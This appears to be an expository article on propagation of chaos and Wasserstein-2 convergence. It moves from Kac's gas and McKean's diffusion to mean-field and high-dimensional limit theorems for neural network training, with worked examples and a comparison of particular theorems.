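# Propagation of chaos and Wasserstein-2 limit theorems for learning dynamics

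## Interacting particles and what asymptotic independence means

Propagation of chaos is a property of large systems of interacting random particles. The particles start out independent, and their interactions make them dependent. But as the total number of particles grows, any fixed number of them behave more and more like independent copies of a single random process. "Chaos" here means statistical independence, not sensitivity to initial conditions as in dynamical systems. The idea comes from the theory of gases. *Propagation of chaos*, a survey by Chaintron and Diez (2022), lists the training of neural networks among its recent applications.

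A large network has millions or billions of parameters, and gradient descent updates each of them using quantities that depend on all the others, so nobody can follow them one at a time. But the quantities of interest in a training run, such as the loss or the norm of the weights, are mostly averages over many similar units. If those units are nearly independent, their averages are nearly deterministic, and one can hope to compute these averages from an equation for one typical unit.

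A particle, in what follows, is one of the many similar units whose evolution one follows: a neuron, a coordinate of the parameter vector, or the model's prediction on one training sample. Write $X_1,\dots,X_n$ for the values of the $n$ particles. Their empirical distribution

$$\mu_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{X_i}$$

gives weight $1/n$ to each observed value ($\delta_x$ is a unit of mass at the point $x$). Every average $\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(X_i)$ is an integral of the function $\varphi$ against $\mu_n$, so whoever knows $\mu_n$ knows all the averages. Note that $\mu_n$ is itself random: a new random seed gives a new $\mu_n$.

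Particles are exchangeable if relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. According to Guérin's (2026) lecture course, *Stochastic interacting particle systems*, particles stay exchangeable if their starting values are exchangeable and they interact only through symmetric quantities, such as their mean or their empirical distribution. The hidden neurons of one layer are an example, provided their initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, because swapping two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes.

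### Kac's gas

Boltzmann derived his equation for a dilute gas by assuming that the velocities of two randomly chosen molecules are independent. Chaintron and Diez recount that this led to fierce debate, because the equation's consequences seemed to contradict the reversibility of the molecules' motion. The assumption cannot be exactly right, since collisions create dependence. Gottlieb, in *The Propagation of Molecular Chaos by Markov Transitions*, explains that it might still be nearly right because, among so many molecules, two chosen at random have little effect on each other.

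Mark Kac turned this into mathematics in 1956, using a gas simple enough to analyse. Carlen, Carvalho and Loss (2011), in *Kinetic Theory and the Kac Master Equation*, describe the model. Each of $n$ particles has a velocity $v_i$ on the line. At random times two particles collide: one draws a pair $(i,j)$ uniformly, draws an angle $\theta$ from a symmetric density $\rho$, and rotates the pair of velocities,

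$$(v_i,v_j)\;\to\;(v_i\cos\theta-v_j\sin\theta,\;\;v_i\sin\theta+v_j\cos\theta).$$

A rotation preserves $v_i^2+v_j^2$, so the total energy never changes. With the normalisation $\sum_i v_i^2=n$, the velocity vector moves on a sphere of radius $\sqrt n$. Kac gave up conservation of momentum because, in one dimension, if both energy and momentum are conserved, colliding particles can only pass through each other or swap velocities.

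These velocities can never be independent, since their squares must add up to $n$. How much does that matter? In the long run the velocity vector is uniform on the sphere, and then the dependence is easy to compute. The sum of the squares is constant, so its variance is zero:

$$0=n\operatorname{Var}(v_1^2)+n(n-1)\operatorname{Cov}(v_1^2,v_2^2).$$

On this sphere $v_1^2$ has mean $1$ and $v_1^4$ has mean $3n/(n+2)$, so $v_1^2$ has variance $2(n-1)/(n+2)$ and its covariance with $v_2^2$ is $-2/(n+2)$. Two particles are therefore dependent at every $n$, but the dependence decays like $1/n$. Carlen and colleagues compute the joint density of any fixed $k$ velocities. It is proportional to $(1-\sum_{i\le k}v_i^2/n)^{(n-k-2)/2}$, which tends to $e^{-\sum_{i\le k}v_i^2/2}$ as $n$ grows. Up to a constant, this limit is the density of $k$ independent standard Gaussians.

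Kac's definition of chaos extends this example to any limiting distribution. Let $\mu$ be a fixed probability distribution. A sequence of exchangeable systems, one for each $n$, is $\mu$-chaotic if for every fixed $k$ and all bounded continuous functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\varphi_1(X_1)\cdots\varphi_k(X_k)\big]\;\longrightarrow\;\prod_{i=1}^k\int\varphi_i\,d\mu\qquad(n\to\infty).$$

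As $n$ grows with $k$ fixed, the joint distribution of any $k$ particles converges weakly to that of $k$ independent draws from $\mu$, meaning that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. This does not require all $n$ particles to be jointly independent. Kac called this convergence the "Boltzmann property".

Kac then proved that the collisions preserve the property. If the velocities are chaotic at time $0$ with density $f_0$, they are chaotic at every later time $t$, with a density $f(v,t)$ that solves

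$$\partial_t f(v,t)=2\int\rho(\theta)\,d\theta\int dw\,\big(f(v',t)f(w',t)-f(v,t)f(w,t)\big),$$

where $(v',w')$ is the rotated pair. The products on the right are where chaos enters. Collisions involve two particles, so the rate of change of the one-particle density depends on the joint density of two. The equation for that joint density involves three particles, and so on up to $n$. Independence replaces the joint density of two particles by $f(v)f(w)$, and the chain stops at one equation. The price is that the equation is now nonlinear, whereas the evolution of the full $n$-particle density was linear.

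Kac's model greatly simplifies real collisions. The later work summarised in *About Kac's Program in Kinetic Theory* proved propagation of chaos for two realistic interactions, hard spheres and true Maxwell molecules.

### Predictable averages and independent pairs

Exchangeable particles are nearly independent exactly when their averages are nearly deterministic. More precisely, the system is $\mu$-chaotic if and only if the random empirical distribution $\mu_n$ converges in law to the fixed distribution $\mu$. This theorem is in Sznitman's 1991 Saint-Flour lectures, the standard reference for the subject. The second of Guérin's lectures, *Kac's propagation of chaos*, has a complete proof, which is short enough to give here.

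Suppose first that the system is chaotic. Take a bounded continuous $\varphi$ and expand the variance of its average. The square of the sum has $n$ terms with a repeated index and $n(n-1)$ terms with two different indices, and by exchangeability all the terms of each type have the same expectation. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(X_i)\Big)=\frac1n\operatorname{Var}\varphi(X_1)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\operatorname{Cov}\big(\varphi(X_1),\varphi(X_2)\big).$$

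The first term vanishes as $n$ grows because $\varphi$ is bounded. The second vanishes if and only if the covariance of a single pair does. Chaos with $k=2$ makes that covariance go to zero, and chaos with $k=1$ makes the mean of the average converge to $\int\varphi\,d\mu$. So every such average converges in mean square to that integral, which is enough for $\mu_n$ to converge to $\mu$.

For the converse, suppose that $\mu_n$ converges to $\mu$. The product $\prod_{i\le k}\frac1n\sum_j\varphi_i(X_j)$ is an average over all $n^k$ ways of choosing $k$ indices. By exchangeability, $\mathbb E[\varphi_1(X_1)\cdots\varphi_k(X_k)]$ is the expectation of the same average restricted to choices with no repeats. Repeats are rare when $n$ is large, making up about 0.3% of the choices for $n=1000$ and $k=3$. If $C$ bounds all the functions, the two expectations differ by at most $2C^k\,k(k-1)/n$. Each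 factor of the product converges to a constant by assumption, so the product converges to $\prod_i\int\varphi_i\,d\mu$. Since the product is bounded, its expectation has the same limit, and so does the expectation for $k$ distinct particles.

The first half of the proof uses only pairs, and the second half reaches a conclusion for every $k$, so asymptotic independence of two particles implies asymptotic independence of any fixed number. Gottlieb credits this fact to Sznitman and Tanaka. It is special to exchangeable systems with large $n$, since pairwise independence of a few random variables does not in general imply joint independence.

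Exchangeability alone does not imply chaos. Suppose a coin's bias is drawn once, as 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the coin is then tossed $n$ times. The tosses are exchangeable, but any two have covariance 0.09, the variance of the bias, however large $n$ is. The fraction of heads settles near 0.2 in some runs and near 0.8 in others, so the empirical distribution converges within each run, but its limit varies between runs. The analogue in training would be a random quantity that differs between seeds and pushes every neuron in the same direction.

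If the particles are not exchangeable, relabeling them at random makes them exchangeable without changing the empirical distribution. The theorem then applies to $k$ particles picked at random from the system. A statement about empirical distributions is therefore still meaningful when the particles play different roles, though it no longer describes any specific particle.

### From the starting time to later times

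Propagation of chaos means that a system that is chaotic at time $0$ stays chaotic at each later time, usually with a different limiting distribution $\mu_t$. Gottlieb requires this for every chaotic start, whereas others require it only when the particles are exactly independent at the start.

An example by Gottlieb separates the two definitions. Each particle is in state 0 or 1. If all of them are in state 0, they stay there; otherwise they all jump to state 1. If the particles start independently, each with the same positive probability of being in state 1, the probability that all of them start in state 0 vanishes as $n$ grows. The system therefore ends with every particle in state 1 with probability tending to one, which is chaotic. If that initial probability is zero, every particle stays in state 0, which is also chaotic. Suppose instead that exactly one particle, chosen at random,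 starts in state 1. This start is chaotic with limit "every particle in state 0", because the probability that any fixed $k$ particles include the chosen one tends to zero. Yet all the particles jump to state 1. If a fair coin toss decides whether to include the particle in state 1, the start is still chaotic with the same limit, but the outcome is all zeros or all ones with probability one half each, which is not chaotic.

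The problem is a discontinuity, because changing one particle in $n$ does not affect the limiting distribution but changes the outcome for every particle. Gottlieb proved that a deterministic rule that treats all particles alike propagates chaos, in the strong sense, exactly when the limit of the later empirical distribution is a continuous function of the limit of the initial one. Full-batch gradient descent on the neurons of a layer is such a rule. Weights at initialisation are usually independent draws, so the weaker definition often suffices for a run from scratch. But a run resumed from a checkpoint starts with particles that are at best asymptotically independent, so it needs the stronger definition.

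Kac's particles jump when they collide. Henry McKean showed in 1966 that the same reduction works for particles that move continuously and influence each other all the time, which is closer to what happens in training. Guérin presents McKean's model in the form that Sznitman used as a "laboratory example":

$$dX_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nK(X_i,X_j)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_i .$$

Here $K(x,y)$ is the push that a particle at $y$ exerts on a particle at $x$, and the $B_i$ are independent Brownian motions, which supply each particle with its own noise. The sum is the integral of $K(X_i,\cdot)$ against the empirical distribution. If the empirical distribution converges to a fixed $\mu_t$, one can put $\mu_t$ in its place, and each particle then follows

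$$dX=\Big(\int K(X,y)\,\mu_t(dy)\Big)dt+\sqrt2\,dB,\qquad \mu_t=\text{the distribution of }X_t .$$

This is a mean-field limit, in which the particle responds to the distribution of all particles rather than to particular ones. The equation is self-consistent, meaning that the distribution driving the particle must be the particle's own. Propagation of chaos holds if the starting values are independent and $K$ is smooth and zero outside a bounded set. The usual proof compares each particle with a copy driven by the same noise, where the copies are independent of each other.

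The "value" of a particle can be its position at one time, its positions at a fixed finite list of times (a finite-time tuple), or its whole path. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) distinguishes pointwise propagation of chaos, which concerns one time at a time, from pathwise propagation, which concerns entire trajectories. For example, knowing the distribution of weights after 100 steps and the distribution after 200 steps is not enough to tell whether the weights that were large at step 100 are still the large ones at step 200. That requires the joint distribution of a weight's values at the two steps.

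### The Wasserstein-2 distance

Weak convergence and Kac's chaos are both qualitative notions. Measuring how close a finite system is to its limit requires a distance between distributions. *On Kac's Chaos And Related Problems* (2012) restates Kac's chaos as convergence to zero of a transport distance between the joint distribution of $k$ particles and the product distribution. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for generalized Kac particle systems* (2014) uses the distance between the empirical distribution and the limit.

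A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a joint distribution for a pair $(X,Y)$ in which $X$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ has distribution $\nu$. It amounts to a plan for moving the mass of $\mu$ until it has the shape of $\nu$. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the root-mean-square displacement under the cheapest plan:

$$W_2(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf_{\text{couplings}}\mathbb E\,|X-Y|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

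As an example, let $\mu$ put weight one half on each of the points 0 and 2, and let $\nu$ put weight one half on each of 1 and 3. A transport plan is determined by the fraction $q$ of the mass at 0 that goes to 3 instead of 1, since the same fraction of the mass at 2 must then go to 1. The moves from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 1 have squared displacements 9 and 1, which average 5. The rest of the mass moves one step to the right, with squared displacement 1. The mean squared displacement is therefore $(1-q)+5q=1+4q$. It is smallest at $q=0$, so $W_2=1$. Drawing $X$ and $Y$ independently corresponds to $q=1/2$ and gives a mean squared displacement of 3.

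Convergence in $W_2$ is equivalent to weak convergence together with convergence of second moments. If $W_2(\nu_n,\mu)\to0$, there are couplings of $X_n\sim\nu_n$ and $X\sim\mu$ with $\mathbb E|X_n-X|^2\to0$. The expectations of bounded continuous functions then converge, and by the triangle inequality the root-mean-square sizes of $X_n$ and $X$ differ by at most $W_2(\nu_n,\mu)$. Conversely, if $\nu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$, we can construct $X_n$ and $X$ together so that $X_n\to X$ with probability one. Convergence of second moments rules out any contribution from rare huge values, so $\mathbb E|X_n-X|^2\to0$.

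The condition on second moments excludes some weakly convergent sequences. For example, the measure with mass $1-1/n$ at zero and mass $1/n$ at $\sqrt n$ converges weakly to a point mass at zero, because an event of probability $1/n$ changes the expectation of a bounded function by at most order $1/n$. But its second moment is $\frac1n\cdot n=1$ for every $n$, and so is its $W_2$ distance to the limit. In a vector of $n$ parameters, this corresponds to a single coordinate with as much squared norm as $n$ coordinates of size 1. Convergence in $W_2$ rules this out, which is one reason to use it for training.

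If exchangeable particles are $\mu$-chaotic and the second moment of a single particle, $\mathbb E|X_1|^2$, converges to $\int|x|^2\,d\mu$, then $W_2(\mu_n,\mu)$ converges to zero in probability. Averages of continuous functions that grow at most quadratically, such as the squared error, then converge too.

### A model with an exact solution

In one case all of this reduces to arithmetic. Take

$$dX_i=-a\,X_i\,dt+b\,(M-X_i)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_i,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nX_j .$$

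A force of strength $a$ pulls each particle towards zero, roughly as weight decay pulls a parameter, and a force of strength $b$ pulls it towards the current mean. Guérin's course uses the same attraction to the mean in a model of biological neurons, where electrical synapses draw the membrane potentials together.

Averaging the $n$ equations makes the attraction cancel:

$$dM=-a\,M\,dt+\sqrt2\,d\bar B,\qquad \bar B=\frac1n\sum_jB_j .$$

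The averaged noise $\bar B$ has variance $t/n$ at time $t$. The variance of $M$ therefore changes at rate $-2a\operatorname{Var}(M)+2/n$, and it settles at $1/(an)$. Subtracting the equation for $M$ from the one for $X_i$ gives the deviation $Y_i=X_i-M$,

$$dY_i=-(a+b)\,Y_i\,dt+\sqrt2\,d(B_i-\bar B).$$

The noise here has variance $1-1/n$ per unit time, so the variance of $Y_i$ settles at $(1-1/n)/(a+b)$. For two different particles the noises $B_i-\bar B$ and $B_j-\bar B$ have covariance $-1/n$ per unit time, and the covariance of $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ settles at $-1/(n(a+b))$. Finally, $\bar B$ is uncorrelated with $B_i-\bar B$, so in the long run the contributions of $M$ and of the deviations simply add. With $a=b=1$:

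$$\operatorname{Var}(X_i)=\frac1n+\frac12\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=\frac12+\frac1{2n},\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\frac1n-\frac1{2n}=\frac1{2n}.$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of $1/(n+1)$. The limit equation replaces $M$ by the expectation of $X$, which decays to zero, so in the long run a typical particle follows $dX=-2X\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB$, with variance $1/2$. As a check, a lone particle equals its own mean, so the attraction term vanishes and the variance should be 1, which matches the variance formula at $n=1$.

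All these distributions are Gaussian with mean zero, and for two such distributions on the line $W_2$ is the difference of the standard deviations.

| $n$ | Variance of one particle | Correlation of two particles | $W_2$ from one particle's distribution to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.0099 | 0.0035 |
| 1000 | 0.5005 | 0.0010 | 0.00035 |

Dependence builds up as the particles interact. If they start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/2$, the same equations give a covariance of $(1-e^{-2t})/(2n)$ between any two of them at time $t$. This covariance grows from zero and never exceeds $1/(2n)$.

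The long-run covariances are exactly those of $X_i=Z_i+S$, where the $Z_i$ are independent with variance $1/2$ and $S$ is a shift common to all particles, with variance $1/(2n)$. When $n$ is large, the shift is negligible for any two particles, but it still doubles the variance of the average $M$ of all $n$, from the $1/(2n)$ expected of independent particles with the limiting variance to $1/n$. An error bar for the mean that assumes independence is therefore too short by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every $n$. The $W_2$ distance between the joint distribution of $k$ particles and that of $k$ independent draws from the limit is $\sqrt{1/2+k/(2n)}-\sqrt{1/2}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows with $k$ fixed but stays at about 0.29 when $k=n$. Propagation of chaos is thus enough to predict the value of an average, but too weak to predict its fluctuations.

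Without the pull towards zero, propagation of chaos still holds at any fixed time, but not uniformly in time. If $a=0$ and $b>0$, nothing holds the particles' mean in place, and noise adds a variance of $2t/n$ to it by time $t$. For fixed $t$ this variance vanishes as $n$ grows, but by time $t=n$ the mean has moved a distance of order one, while the mean in the limit equation has not moved. The fourth of Guérin's lectures, *2026 Kyoto Lecture4* (2026), has the same conclusion for a general class of particles that attract one another with no outside force, of which this system is the simplest example.

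## Stating the claim: particles, scaling, time points and distance

The particles are given in Kac's gas and McKean's diffusion, but in a training run they have to be chosen. The same network can be divided into similar units in more than one way, and each division leads to a different theorem, with its own scaling and source of randomness. Below, $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, $n$ the number of training samples and $d$ the dimension of the data.

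### Neurons, coordinates and predictions

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, take neurons as particles. Their network has one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the particle $w_i\in\mathbb R^d$ is the vector of weights entering neuron $i$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared loss then gives, after one multiplies the gradient by $m/2$,

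$$\dot w_i=\nabla F(w_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_1U(w_i,w_j),$$

with $F(w)=\mathbb E[y\,\sigma(w^\top x)]$ and $U(w,w')=\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x)\,\sigma(w'^\top x)]$. The expectations are over the data, and $\nabla_1$ is the gradient in the first argument. The first term moves each neuron towards features that correlate with the label $y$, and the sum moves it away from features that the other neurons already supply. Since the sum is an average over the empirical distribution of the neurons, this is McKean's model with a different force and no noise.

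In *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2026) fix the number of hidden neurons at $k$ and let $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d\to\delta$, the proportional limit. The parameter is now a $d\times k$ matrix $\theta$ whose columns are the neurons. The particles are its rows, and row $\theta_j$ holds the $k$ weights attached to input coordinate $j$. For a network with 4 hidden neurons and 1000 inputs, the matrix has 1000 rows but only 4 columns, too few for the distribution of the columns to be informative.

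The training samples form a second population. The prediction vector on sample $i$ is $r_i=\theta^\top x_i$, and if $X$ is the $n\times d$ data matrix and $\ell(r)$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the predictions, gradient flow reads

$$r=X\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=-\frac1\delta X^\top\ell(r).$$

Coordinate $j$ and prediction $i$ act on each other with the same strength $x_{ij}$. These strengths are random and differ from pair to pair, so the force on a coordinate is not a function of the empirical distribution, and the usual comparison with independent copies does not apply. The limit equations come instead from dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method physicists developed for disordered magnets. According to Celentano and colleagues, the proportional limit is the richest one. If $n/d\to0$, gradient flow quickly finds a global minimum for most reasonable losses, and if $n/d\to\infty$,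 it follows the gradient of the population loss, which is much simpler.

In residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input, the averaging can also happen across layers. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) describes such a limit for the training dynamics, in which individual layers need not reach their own mean-field limits. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) treats the additional limit of a large embedding dimension.

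Papers on transformers often treat tokens as particles, which changes the meaning of "time". In *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026), $t$ is the layer index and the number of particles is the number of tokens in the context. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves propagation of chaos for such tokens with fixed parameters. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues, 2026) proves that at inference the token distribution rapidly concentrates on the image of the initial distribution under a projection that depends on the key, query and value matrices. The weights stay fixed while the tokens evolve, so this evolution gives no information about training.

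### Scaling

For a limit to be useful, the particles must move by order one while the loss changes by order one. For neurons, whether this is possible depends on the factor in front of the sum. We write this factor as $m^{-a}$ and the learning rate as $m^b$, and we give each neuron a fixed random sign so that the output starts near zero.

The derivative of the output with respect to one neuron's weights is of order $m^{-a}$, so each neuron moves at speed $m^{b-a}$. The output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over $m$ neurons, of this derivative times this speed:

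$$m\cdot m^{-a}\cdot m^{b-a}=m^{1+b-2a}.$$

The neurons' contributions add up instead of cancelling because they all have the same sign: on the sample that produced the gradient, each is the error times a squared derivative. The output changes at a rate of order one only if $b = 2a-1$, and each neuron then moves at speed $m^{a-1}$.

With $1/m$ scaling ($a=1$), the neurons move at speed one. The required learning rate is proportional to $m$, which explains the factor $m/2$ above. With $1/\sqrt m$ scaling ($a=1/2$), they move at speed $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.01 for a width of 10,000. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would make these neurons move by order one, but the output would then change a hundred times too fast.

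Pairing each neuron with its own starting point is one way to transport the initial empirical distribution to the current one. So under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling the $W_2$ distance between the two is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, and in the limit the distribution of neurons never changes. Propagation of chaos still holds, but only because the neurons keep their independent initial weights. The network learns only through small coordinated displacements, which vanish from the limit of the empirical distribution. This is the neural tangent kernel limit. Glasgow and Bruna point out that training reaches a global minimum in this limit too, but without learning features.

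E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, review an early theorem to this effect. Their "conventional" network has no factor in front of the sum, and its outer weights start at zero or at size $1/\sqrt m$. When they start at zero and the width $m$ is far above $n^2$, the network's output stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of a random feature model throughout training. Such a model freezes the inner weights at their initial values and trains only the outer ones. In one experiment, the network was trained to fit a single target neuron from 200 samples in dimension 19. With 2000 neurons, it followed the random feature model. With 30 neurons, it did so only at first; then most outer weights shrank, a few neurons dominated, and both training and test error fell further.

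In the proportional limit the data need scaling too. The entries of $X$ have variance $1/d$, so each sample has length about 1. The coordinates of $\theta$ and the predictions are of order one. The gradient of the mean loss with respect to one coordinate is then only of order $1/d$, and authors compensate for this in different ways. Celentano and colleagues multiply the loss by $d$. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, keep the mean loss and take $d/\eta$ updates as the unit of time, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, count time in epochs, with a learning rate at which each coordinate moves by order one per epoch. Comparing curves across these papers therefore requires converting the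 time units. With $d=1024$, $n=2048$, batches of 10 and $\eta=10$, Nishiyama and Imaizumi's unit is about 102 updates, or half an epoch.

Another common convention gives each sample length $\sqrt d$ and the parameter vector length 1. A typical parameter coordinate $\theta_j$ is then about $1/\sqrt d$, so the empirical distribution of the raw coordinates converges to a point mass at zero regardless of training, and the theorem has to be about the rescaled coordinates $\sqrt d\,\theta_j$ instead.

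### What is random

Independence is always relative to some source of randomness. For neurons, this is usually the initialisation. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025), dropout switches neurons off at random, but if each neuron updates often enough, this noise averages out, and in the limit "the only source of randomness is the initialization". Two neurons that start with the same weights then follow the same path.

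It is less obvious what it means for two coordinates to be independent. If gradient flow starts at $\theta=0$ on a fixed dataset, nothing is random, and every coordinate at every time is just a number.

A small calculation helps. Let $k=1$, let the loss be $\frac12\sum_i(x_i^\top\theta-y_i)^2$, let the $x_{ij}$ be independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and let the labels be pure noise with variance 1, independent of $X$. At time zero, coordinate $j$ moves with velocity

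$$\dot\theta_j=\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,y_i .$$

Given the labels, these $d$ velocities are independent Gaussians over draws of $X$, with variance $\sum_iy_i^2/d\approx\delta$. For a fixed $X$, they are $d$ fixed numbers whose histogram is close to that Gaussian. The claim about the histogram therefore applies to a single dataset, whereas independence is a property of the distribution over draws of $X$.

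Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*, study gradient flow with added Brownian noise in linear regression. They prove that the empirical distribution of the coordinates converges almost surely, meaning with probability one over everything random. As a corollary, the trajectories of any fixed number of coordinates become independent if relabelling the coordinates does not change the law of the data matrix or that of the true and initial parameters. They stress that this independence is over all the randomness, including the data matrix, and leave the version conditional on part of it to future work.

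The difference affects how one tests a prediction. Suppose the initial weights in the example are random with mean zero, and someone retrains on one dataset with a thousand seeds. The initial velocity of coordinate 17, averaged over seeds, is $\sum_ix_{i,17}\,y_i$, which depends on the dataset and the coordinate. A histogram of coordinate 17 over seeds therefore has a centre specific to both and does not match the limiting law. One should instead take the histogram over all coordinates in one run, or over many datasets for one coordinate.

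### Distance

As the previous section showed, weak convergence misses a single coordinate of size $\sqrt d$ in a vector whose other coordinates are zero. $W_2$ detects it because the mean square of the coordinates stays at 1.

Squared error depends on exactly this. Let the vector be the estimation error $\theta-\theta^*$ in linear regression, where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. On a fresh sample $x$ whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $1/d$, the expected squared prediction error, apart from label noise, is

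$$\mathbb E\big[(x^\top(\theta-\theta^*))^2\big]=\frac1d\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2=1 .$$

The test error computed from the weak limit would be zero. The same can happen with the training error if one of the $n$ residuals is $\sqrt n$ and the others are zero.

Theorems differ in the type of convergence they prove. Celentano and colleagues prove weak convergence, with bounded test functions, for a broad class of data entries. For Gaussian entries, they also allow test functions that grow quadratically. Fan and Wang prove convergence in $W_2$ and use it to derive limits for the training loss and the overlap $\frac1d\theta^\top\theta^*$ between learned and true parameters. The test error requires a further argument because it is not an average over training samples. For Gaussian data, the pair $(x^\top\theta,x^\top\theta^*)$ on a fresh sample $x$ is Gaussian given the parameters, and its covariance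 consists of overlaps. The test error is therefore a function of the overlaps and converges with them.

Convergence in $W_2$ does not control the average fourth power of the coordinates or the largest coordinate. If one of $d$ coordinates equals $d^{1/4}$ and the rest are zero, the $W_2$ distance from their empirical distribution to a point mass at zero is $d^{-1/4}$, which vanishes as $d \to \infty$. But the average fourth power is 1 for every $d$, and the largest coordinate tends to infinity.

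Glasgow and Bruna make a weaker claim, which they call weak propagation of chaos. They bound only the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite and the infinite network. If the activation function is $L$-Lipschitz, the outputs of two networks at $x$ differ by at most $L\|x\|$ times the $W_2$ distance between their neuron distributions, so $W_2$ convergence implies convergence of the output. The converse fails, for example, with a linear activation, because the output then depends only on the mean of the neurons.

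### Time points

In one system of particles, each particle draws a standard Gaussian value at the start and keeps it. In a second system, each particle draws a fresh, independent standard Gaussian value at every time. At any single time, a particle's value has the same law in both systems, so the $W_2$ distance between the two laws is zero. Between two different times, however, the mean squared displacement is 0 in the frozen system and $1+1=2$ in the redrawn one. The $W_2$ distance between the joint laws of a particle's values at the two times is $\sqrt{4-2\sqrt2}\approx1.08$.

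In training, the corresponding quantity is $\frac1d\|\theta^t-\theta^s\|^2$, the squared distance between the parameters at times $s$ and $t$, divided by $d$. Celentano and colleagues give it as an example of what the theory can compute. Computing it requires the joint law of a coordinate at the two times and convergence of second moments. The DMFT equations themselves contain averages of products at two times, so they cannot even be written in terms of single-time laws.

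The natural statement is therefore about finite-time tuples. For fixed times $t_1,\dots,t_L$ in a fixed interval $[0,T]$,

$$W_2\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\delta_{(\theta_j^{t_1},\dots,\theta_j^{t_L},\,\theta_j^*)},\ \operatorname{Law}(\theta^{t_1},\dots,\theta^{t_L},\theta^*)\Big)\longrightarrow0,$$

where $\theta^t$ without an index is the limiting process for one coordinate. The true value $\theta_j^*$ is in the tuple for the same reason as the several times: the overlap depends on how the two are paired. Fan and Wang prove this almost surely for minibatch training, with a matching statement for the predictions. Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove the version without $\theta_j^*$, and add it for models with a true parameter. Their convergence is in probability, and their dynamics is a diffusion that approximates minibatch training. They also restate their theorem as convergence of averages $\frac1d\sum_j\psi(\theta_j^{t_l})$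 at each of finitely many times, and call the two equivalent. They are not, since the frozen and the redrawn system have the same averages of this form. The theorem is the stronger of the two statements.

Convergence at finitely many times does not control the path between them. Suppose that each of $d$ particles stays at zero except for one triangular spike of height 1 and width $1/d$, at its own random time, uniform on $[0,1]$. About $L$ of the $d$ particles are in a spike at one of $L$ fixed times, so every finite-time tuple converges to zero in $W_2$ as $d$ grows, even though every path reaches 1.

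Tightness excludes this. Let $\omega_j(h)$ be the largest change of particle $j$ within any time interval of length $h$. If the starting values converge in distribution, tightness holds when, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the fraction of particles with $\omega_j(h)>\varepsilon$ tends to 0 as $h\to0$, uniformly in $d$. Tightness and convergence of the joint distributions at every finite set of times together imply that the distribution of whole paths converges weakly.

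For gradient flow one can often check it in two lines. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\theta_j^t-\theta_j^s|^2\le|t-s|\int_0^T|\dot\theta_j^r|^2\,dr .$$

If the integral, averaged over the particles, is at most $E$ for every $d$, then by Markov's inequality the fraction with $\omega_j(h)>\varepsilon$ is at most $hE/\varepsilon^2$. For the spikes the integral is $4d$, which is unbounded in $d$. Brownian paths have no velocity, so for noisy training one bounds increments instead. It suffices, for example, that the average of $|\theta_j^t-\theta_j^s|^4$ is at most a constant times $|t-s|^2$. $W_2$ convergence of paths, where the distance between two paths is the largest gap between them, also requires that no mass escapes in $\sup_t|\theta_j^t|^2$.

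Celentano and colleagues prove weak convergence of whole paths, and Fan and colleagues prove it in $W_2$. Fan and Wang prove convergence only for the values at finitely many times. In their limit, the prediction on a sample jumps when a minibatch contains that sample, so a result for whole paths would need a path space that allows jumps. Convergence of whole paths is needed for quantities such as the average over samples of each sample's largest prediction during training. Convergence at fixed times is also not enough for early stopping, because the stopping time depends on the run.

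### A checklist

The following questions pin down what a theorem of this kind claims. The answers are for one theorem about neurons and one about coordinates.

| Question | Glasgow and Bruna | Fan and Wang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is one particle? | The weights entering one neuron | One row of the parameter matrix, or the predictions on one sample |
| Which sizes grow? | Width $m$ | $n$ and $d$, with $n/d$ tending to a constant |
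| In what unit of time does a particle move by order one? | Gradient-flow time, with the gradient multiplied by $m/2$ | One epoch |
| What is random? | Initial weights and training samples | Data, minibatches and, if one draws them at random, initial weights |
| What converges, and in what distance? | The network's output, in mean square over inputs | Empirical distributions, in $W_2$ |
| At which times? | Each time separately, with one bound for all times if the limiting loss decays fast enough | Any fixed finite list of times jointly, within a fixed number of epochs |
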